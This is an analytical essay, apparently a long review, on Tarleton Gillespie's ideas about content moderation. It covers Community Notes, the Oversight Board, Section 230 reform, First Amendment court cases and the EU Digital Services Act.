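The book adds a more mundane reason, that platforms copy one another's rules. Instagram took its first community guidelines directly from Flickr's, and many small sites have copied a large platform's rules and changed the name. Apple also imposes a common minimum standard, because a service that depends on iPhone users has to satisfy Apple's reviewers.

Gillespie told Farrell that the rules might look less similar if one also considered Reddit, Gab, or China's Weibo. In the book he predicts almost the opposite, that across the next six thousand smaller platforms the consistencies would be "much more striking than the differences". Both can be right, because Gab and Weibo have political reasons to differ, while a small hobby site has no reason to write its own rules. Policies with similar headings can also differ greatly in detail. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words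 in Bluesky's moderation policy and 26,000 in Meta's.

Language models could also make moderation more alike across platforms if many platforms rely on the same few models. Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their decisions, and each model left roughly half of the 177 rules uncited. Many of those rules may not have applied to the posts. But if a model mostly applies a general notion of what is offensive, two platforms using it could write different policies and get much the same moderation.

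### Handing decisions back to the public

Gillespie ended the interview by saying that moderation is hard because "it's not customer service, it's governance". A platform that decides what counts as hate speech decides it for everybody, including people who would define it differently. He therefore wanted users to act as a public and make more of the hard decisions themselves, or else "thoughtful regulation designed to protect the interests of the public", but he didn't name a law or a procedure.

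It isn't obvious who this public is. If it means everyone a decision affects, the definition Gillespie takes from Dewey, it changes from case to case and includes people who don't use the platform. The Sandy Hook families had far more at stake in the decision about Jones than most Facebook users did. A vote of all users could also harm minorities, since a worldwide majority might well choose to remove pictures of gay couples kissing. Chance and Chang avoided this by consulting members of the communities the slurs target. That seems right for slurs, but someone has to decide whose opinion counts in each case, and at present that would be the platform.

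Facebook once let users vote on its policies. From 2009 they could veto a change, but only if 30 percent of them took part. In 2012 turnout was 0.038 percent. Most voters opposed the change, but Facebook made it anyway and then abolished the veto. Gillespie argues in the book that Facebook should have treated this as a clumsy first step, because hundreds of thousands of people had voted on an obscure data policy. His argument is reasonable, but a veto would have required hundreds of millions of people to vote, which suggests that Facebook never expected users to block a change.

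He also suggests that platforms could use AI to work out users' civic values from what they already post, and show people where those values clash. He admits he doesn't know how. Language models make the idea more practical than it was in 2018, but it fits badly with his demand that users decide, because users decide nothing when a company infers their values from their posts. Many people also post things they wouldn't defend as citizens.

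Community Notes, which Meta adopted from X, comes closer to what Gillespie asked for, which was for users to share in the judgment as well as the labour. Volunteers write notes to add context to misleading posts, and a note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. But users judge only the notes, and the company still decides what to remove and recommend. Requiring agreement between these raters also makes notes least likely to appear on the most divisive questions.

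The US midterms of November 2026 were the first nationwide American vote since Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers in the country with Community Notes. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that the volunteers' notes covered politicians' own statements, which Meta had exempted from professional fact-checking, but that some of the notes weren't fact checks. The result is mixed for Gillespie's purposes because the volunteers applied their own idea of what readers needed to know, as a self-governing public would, but readers who wanted a false claim corrected didn't always get that.

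Meta is now testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries and wants them to become its standard way of adding context. The Oversight Board, a panel Meta created to review its moderation decisions, says the notes can't replace fact-checking and has asked Meta to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta decides whether to do so, and neither the volunteers nor the people of those countries get a vote.

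Gillespie (2023) has little faith in the Oversight Board, describing it in *The Fact of Content Moderation* as "more like Facebook extruding out a part of itself" than a real partner. This seems to understate the Board's independence. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Board overruled Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a local politician, finding that the video contained hate speech against refugees. Meta must carry out such rulings on individual posts, but it may reject the Board's advice on policy. Even a fully independent Board would be a panel of experts whom users didn't choose, so it resembles a court more than a public governing itself.

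The Board's powers are also poorly suited to automated moderation. In October 2026 it criticised Meta for removing content linked to the anti-Trump "No Kings" movement and to the Brazilian election. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reports that Meta blamed technological glitches, while critics suspected suppression. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) responded with a public statement on protecting elections on Meta's platforms. A ruling can restore a single post or account, but a statement doesn't let anyone outside Meta inspect the software, and without such an inspection users can't tell a glitch from a political decision.

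## The Harvard talk and later appearances: the question of regulation

Gillespie told *The Washington Post* that moderation is governance, but he didn't say what the law should do about it. The question of what platforms owe the public recurred in the publicity for his later talks, and he answered it most fully in a law journal.

Kendra Albert of Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic hosted Gillespie's talk at the Berkman Klein Center, which lasted about 72 minutes. It almost certainly took place on 30 October 2018, the date given in both the web address of the centre's event page and the sign-up form, *RSVP 10-30-18 Tarleton Gillespie* (2018). Democracy Chronicles dates it to 6 November. The form also shows that the event was full. Democracy Chronicles reports that Gillespie stressed transparency and education inside the companies and brought up the ban on Alex Jones, but its account is not very reliable,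 since it describes the book as a study of advertisers' contracts. No transcript has turned up to confirm what the audience asked.

The Berkman Klein Center advertised the talk with three words from the book, "essential, definitional, and constitutional", which express different claims. "Essential" means that a platform can't survive without moderation, an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. "Definitional" means that moderation is part of what makes something a platform. Gillespie adds it to his definition in the book, so a service that hosts and circulates posts without moderating them doesn't count as a platform and can't be a counterexample.

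"Constitutional" here means that moderation constitutes what users see. It doesn't refer to the US Constitution, although Democracy Chronicles seems to have thought it did. A company that picks some posts and drops others is making something out of them, not just delivering them. This claim matters most for regulation because the law has long treated those who make things and those who carry them very differently.

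### The other talks and podcasts

Gillespie appeared with Mike Ananny at Data & Society in September 2018. Ananny considers in his book what kind of free press a self-governing public needs, and he argues for a "public right to hear". The pairing was a good one because people who object to moderation usually do so on behalf of the speaker, but listeners also lose something when a platform removes or buries a post.

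CyberLaw and Business Report's *A Look Inside Social Media Content Moderation with Tarleton Gillespie* (2018), an hour-long podcast, covered the labour behind moderation and attempts to automate it. The Michigan abstract of April 2019 contrasted custodians with "conduits", which only carry messages, and "arbiters", which only rule on them. Gillespie ends his abstract for the Virginia talk by asking what responsibilities the companies have to the public. The *Social Media and Politics* episode of February 2020 also covered how early advertisers and political campaigns took to social media.

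In March 2021, two months after Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump, *Social Media, Speech and Content Moderation at Scale* (Hendrix, 2021) brought Gillespie together with Kate Klonick, Sarah T. Roberts and Jameel Jaffer. Roberts studies moderators' work. Klonick and Jaffer, who directs an institute on the First Amendment, are both lawyers, and the law was by then a large part of the debate.

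### What Section 230 protects

*Platforms Are Not Intermediaries* (Gillespie, 2018) discusses Section 230, part of a 1996 US law meant to keep online pornography away from children. The Supreme Court struck down most of that law in 1997, but Section 230 survived.

Section 230 gives online services two protections. A service isn't legally the publisher of what its users post, so a person defamed by a post can generally sue its author but not the service. A service also keeps this protection when it removes posts in good faith. Companies can therefore moderate a lot, a little or not at all. Gillespie sums up their position with a phrase from their terms of service, "the right but not the responsibility".

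Gillespie argues that the law fits social media badly because Congress wrote it in 1996, before Facebook, YouTube or Google existed, with internet access providers, early search engines and discussion boards in mind. Platforms also blur the distinction in older communications law between telephone companies, which carry private messages and mustn't interfere with them, and broadcasters, which produce something for an audience and are responsible for it. He calls platforms hybrids. Facebook, for example, takes messages that people address to their friends and assembles them into a feed, which he thinks is closer to a broadcast.

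Gillespie proposes keeping Section 230's protection for whatever a platform does as a conduit, including moderation in good faith. A platform that delivers your friends' posts newest first would keep it. Once the platform selects posts to make the experience more valuable and keep people on the site, it would become "more liable" for what it assembles, though he doesn't say how much more. He would also stop marketplaces such as Airbnb and Uber from using Section 230 to escape laws against discrimination.

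The history of Section 230 supports Gillespie less than he suggests. Congress wrote the law largely in response to a 1995 ruling in which a New York court treated Prodigy, an online service, as a publisher because it moderated its discussion boards. So the law was meant from the start for companies that did more than carry messages. Its definitions cover software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", words that Gillespie quotes. A feed that picks and chooses content isn't obviously outside those definitions, though he is right that nobody in 1996 foresaw Facebook's news feed.

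A worse problem is that the proposed line splits what Gillespie himself describes as a single job, tuning each user's feed. If Facebook moves a false story lower in the feed without deleting it, that is both moderation in good faith, which he wants to protect, and selection to improve the experience, which he wants to expose to lawsuits. A cautious company might respond by returning to a plain chronological feed, where the false story would reach more people. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor who admired the book, wrote in a review for Jotwell that she doubted "this distinction would work at all", though she didn't explain why.

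### Obligations in return for protection

Gillespie's other, more practical idea is that Congress could attach obligations to Section 230's protection. He calls the law an enormous gift to a young industry, and points out that American regulators usually asked for something in return for such gifts. A telephone monopoly had to serve everyone, and a licensed broadcaster had to provide things like news or weather alerts. He lists twelve possible obligations. Several would let outsiders see how moderation works, through public reports, audits, an expert panel and data for qualified researchers. Others would give the public an ombudsman to complain to, or give moderators health insurance and protection from psychological harm. Congress would also have to reconsider the law regularly, much as the Library of Congress revisits exceptions to copyright law every three years.

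These are supposed to be rules about how to moderate, "not external standards for what to remove". But one of the twelve is a set of minimum standards, which could include minimum response times and standards "for the worst content", and the latter are standards for what to remove. Response times can also change what a company removes, even if the law never mentions lawful posts. Germany threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they didn't remove obviously unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint, but they faced no fine for removing lawful ones. Daphne Keller, a lawyer who studies platform liability, recounts that Twitter then suspended a satirical magazine for mocking a politician, and Facebook removed a photograph of a bikini top draped over a road sign for speed bumps.

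Gillespie also doesn't say what would happen to a platform that broke a rule. If the penalty were losing Section 230 protection altogether, a platform that filed a report late could face lawsuits over every post it hosts, and no sensible regulator would want to impose that.

The book's last chapter goes further than the law article, and Gillespie admits that some of its ideas are "economically outlandish". He imagines platforms that charge a fee and so don't depend on popularity, and companies that hire only women, queer people and people of colour for ten years, which US employment law would almost certainly forbid. A much more modest proposal would let people who block a harasser on one platform transfer the block to others.

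### The market objection

Will Duffield, who reviewed the book for the Cato Institute's journal in early 2019, agreed with Gillespie that moderation is a commodity. He concluded, as Gillespie doesn't, that if rules are part of the product, people can choose the product whose rules they like. Vimeo is more relaxed than YouTube about nudity, for example, and Full30 is more relaxed about guns. Duffield praised the book highly, but found that Gillespie's support for legislation "rings hollow" after so many pages on how complicated moderation is.

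The best reply is that people can't easily leave. A film-maker can move to Vimeo, but most of the audience will still be on YouTube. Gillespie points out that some people put up with harassment because leaving would mean losing their photographs and friends. Making it easier to move photographs and contacts to another platform would help the market work, so Duffield has reason to support that part of the programme. But competition does little for people who are harmed without being customers, such as the Sandy Hook families.

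Duffield's greater worry is that governments can "launder" censorship through private companies. He notes that American platforms almost uniformly adopted European rules on hate speech after the European Commission threatened to regulate them. A government that can't lawfully ban a post can pressure a company to delete it, and the person who wrote it then has nobody to sue. This objection is strong against informal pressure but weaker against a published law, which a court can strike down. Reports on removals would also help expose informal pressure.

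Gillespie suggested that a government agency review platforms' procedures, and he thought it could avoid appearing to impose a political viewpoint if it stuck to procedure. But a later president can use the same agency to make political demands. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into "tech platform censorship", a complaint that Republicans had been making for years. President Trump also dismissed the commission's two Democratic members. In its comment on the inquiry, the media advocacy group Free Press first insisted that both be allowed to serve out their terms. Samples (2019), in *Why the Government Should Not Regulate Content Moderation of Social Media*, had already observed that people on the left and the right both wanted the government to step in, for opposite reasons.

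### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment stops the US government from telling a newspaper what to print. If choosing posts is like editing a newspaper, the amendment may also stop the government from telling Facebook what to carry. Gillespie thought Section 230's defenders used this argument to make any reform sound like the end of the internet. He thought there were many options between full immunity and full liability.

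The best reply is Balkin's *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018), which argues that governments can regulate social media without violating free speech if they design the rules properly. Balkin would treat the companies as "information fiduciaries", which owe duties to their users much as doctors do to their patients. Most of the obligations Gillespie proposes could fit this approach, since a company required to publish figures or hear appeals can still choose its own rules. But the approach would not cover people who have never opened an account, whom Gillespie includes in the public.

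The courts have since tested the objection. In 2021 Florida and Texas, whose governments thought platforms were silencing conservatives, passed laws restricting what large platforms could remove. An appeals court blocked most of Florida's law in 2022. The journalist Mathew Ingram reported that the court considered moderation an exercise of editorial judgment, but would probably allow requirements to publish clear standards and give users access to their data. It blocked a requirement to explain every removal in detail, which it thought too burdensome.

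In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases on both laws back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. The majority also explained that when Facebook or YouTube applies its content rules to its main feed, the resulting selection is the company's own expression, and that a state can't interfere with it just to get a better political balance.

This is close to what Gillespie meant by "constitutional". He argued that platforms make what people see and therefore owe the public more. The Court accepted a similar description but concluded that it limits what the government may demand of platforms. Gillespie's description isn't wrong, but to support regulation he also needs the argument that platforms got special legal protection and should give something back.

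Lawyers soon tried to use the Court's reasoning against the platforms. Section 230 covers only information from someone else, so it might not cover a feed that is the company's own expression. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to her. The court's position is roughly the rule Gillespie had proposed six years earlier. Another appeals court rejected this approach in 2025, in a suit against Facebook over the Charleston church shooting, so whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations depends on where the suit is filed.

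*Moody* also left open whether the First Amendment protects a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no content rules. The Constitution may give the least protection to selection that just keeps people watching, which is the kind Gillespie most wanted to hold platforms accountable for.

### Too much about Facebook

By October 2020, Gillespie was arguing that the debate about content moderation had become too narrow. According to the abstract for a seminar he gave that month with LSTS, a research group in Brussels, people considered too few platforms, emphasized certain harms and overlooked many ways to moderate. *Expanding the debate about content moderation* (Gillespie, Aufderheide et al., 2020), an article by nine scholars, developed this criticism.

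Facebook was the usual example, and a bad guide to the rest. WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, so it tried to slow down false rumours by reducing the number of times a person could forward a message from twenty to five. It said that such measures had cut forwarding by a quarter, which no outsider could check. The app Fling, which let people send pictures to strangers, was an instant hit until men filled it with explicit images. Apple removed it from its store, and it never recovered, even with a full-time team working on the problem. (Fling is also a better example than the imaginary website in the Techdirt essay, although it was Apple that removed it, and its users might have stayed.)

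Gillespie himself spoke about companies that few people think of as moderators. Cloudflare, which helps keep websites online, dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017, and its chief executive said publicly that he shouldn't have such power. Microsoft, Gillespie's employer, urged the right-wing network Gab to find another host. Gillespie used Microsoft as an example of moderation "by other means" that is harder to see or appeal than a deleted post. He also pointed out that someone who loses access to Twitter, PayPal, a newsletter service and a ticket seller all at once has suffered something closer to censorship than any one of these companies would admit.

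The article's most practical warning is that a law written with Facebook in mind will probably apply to every platform, and that Facebook can best afford to comply. Tushnet had the same fear about the obligations Gillespie proposed, and preferred antitrust law. Gillespie's 2018 list does not exempt small platforms, which seems a real omission. A hobby forum could easily publish its rules, but having to provide an ombudsman and regular audits might force it to close.

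### European law and the position in 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with this problem by exempting small companies from many duties. It includes a good deal of what Gillespie suggested:

| Gillespie's 2018 suggestion | The Digital Services Act |
|---|---|
| Public data on moderation | Regular reports and a public database of decisions |
| Appeals and minimum response times | Free appeals and outside dispute bodies, but no fixed deadline for removals |
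| Data for qualified researchers | Access to the largest platforms' data for research on "systemic risks" |
| Audits | Independent audits of the largest platforms every year |
| Protection for moderators | None, though the largest platforms must report on staffing and training |
| Blocks and flags that users can take elsewhere | None |
| Regular review of the law | A review by November 2027, then every five years |

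The Act also avoids excessive penalties. A platform that neglects its audit can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, but it doesn't become liable for its users' posts. It risks that liability only if it knows about something illegal and fails to act quickly. This is a better design than making legal protection depend on a dozen separate duties. The Act has had problems, such as the gaps in its database, but they are mostly in how such duties are carried out.

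In the United States, Section 230 was still in force in February 2026, when Inserra (2026), in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, defended it as the reason websites can moderate without becoming liable for everything they host. Many reformers have tried to bypass it. Public Knowledge's *Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation* (2024) discusses competition policy, privacy law and product liability, which means suing a company over the design of its service rather than over what somebody posted.

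Even modest transparency rules have met resistance, although transparency, which Gillespie had put at the top of his list, looked like the easiest item to enact. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the part of a California law that made large platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, finding that it probably forced them to speak on controversial subjects.

Congress did adopt something like his minimum standard for the worst content. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request from the victim to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent. Gillespie had explained in 2018 that platforms dislike such cases because they have to decide who is in the picture and whether that person agreed to its publication. The law adds this duty without changing Section 230.

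Scholars still discuss the idea of a bargain. Monteiro (2026) proposes giving user communities primary authority over moderation, with platforms keeping certain listed powers. The two sides would decide how to divide authority through collective bargaining, and Congress could make protection from liability depend on it. This comes closer to Gillespie's wish that users share in the judgment than any of his twelve obligations do, but it would also require someone who can bargain on behalf of a billion people.

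### Whose problems should researchers solve?

Gillespie warned in the law article that small improvements might "hold the existing logic of content moderation in place". In his 2023 commentary, he applied the warning to his own profession, writing that researchers needn't solve the platforms' problems, "at least not on the terms in which they offer them". A company that asks how to detect hate speech more accurately has already decided to keep its business model, to do the detecting itself, and to treat accuracy as the problem. A researcher who takes up the question accepts those decisions, even without taking the company's money or data.

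Gillespie wanted more people to study the existence of moderation itself. A Texas judge who wants less moderation and a feminist who wants more both need an apparatus to carry it out. That apparatus now includes a huge workforce, new government agencies, and charities and fact-checkers who depend on the companies. He expected these arrangements to outlast the platforms, and admitted that this was an odd thing for a Microsoft employee to say.

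Gillespie's warning counts against parts of his own 2018 list. An expert panel with privileged access to a company's data is likely to come to see things as the company does. But somebody facing threats today needs a better reporting tool more than a history of moderation, and if independent researchers won't work on one, only the company's staff will. Gillespie doesn't forbid such work, and his phrase about the companies' "terms" leaves room for it, but he gives little help in distinguishing a question shaped by a company's interests from one that is merely useful.

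Governments can also set the terms of researchers' access. European law now entitles approved researchers to the largest platforms' internal data, which Gillespie had asked for, but only to study systemic risks in the EU and what the platforms do about them. A study of how a drop in elections coverage affects users might qualify, but it would be harder to qualify with a study of how the job affects moderators.
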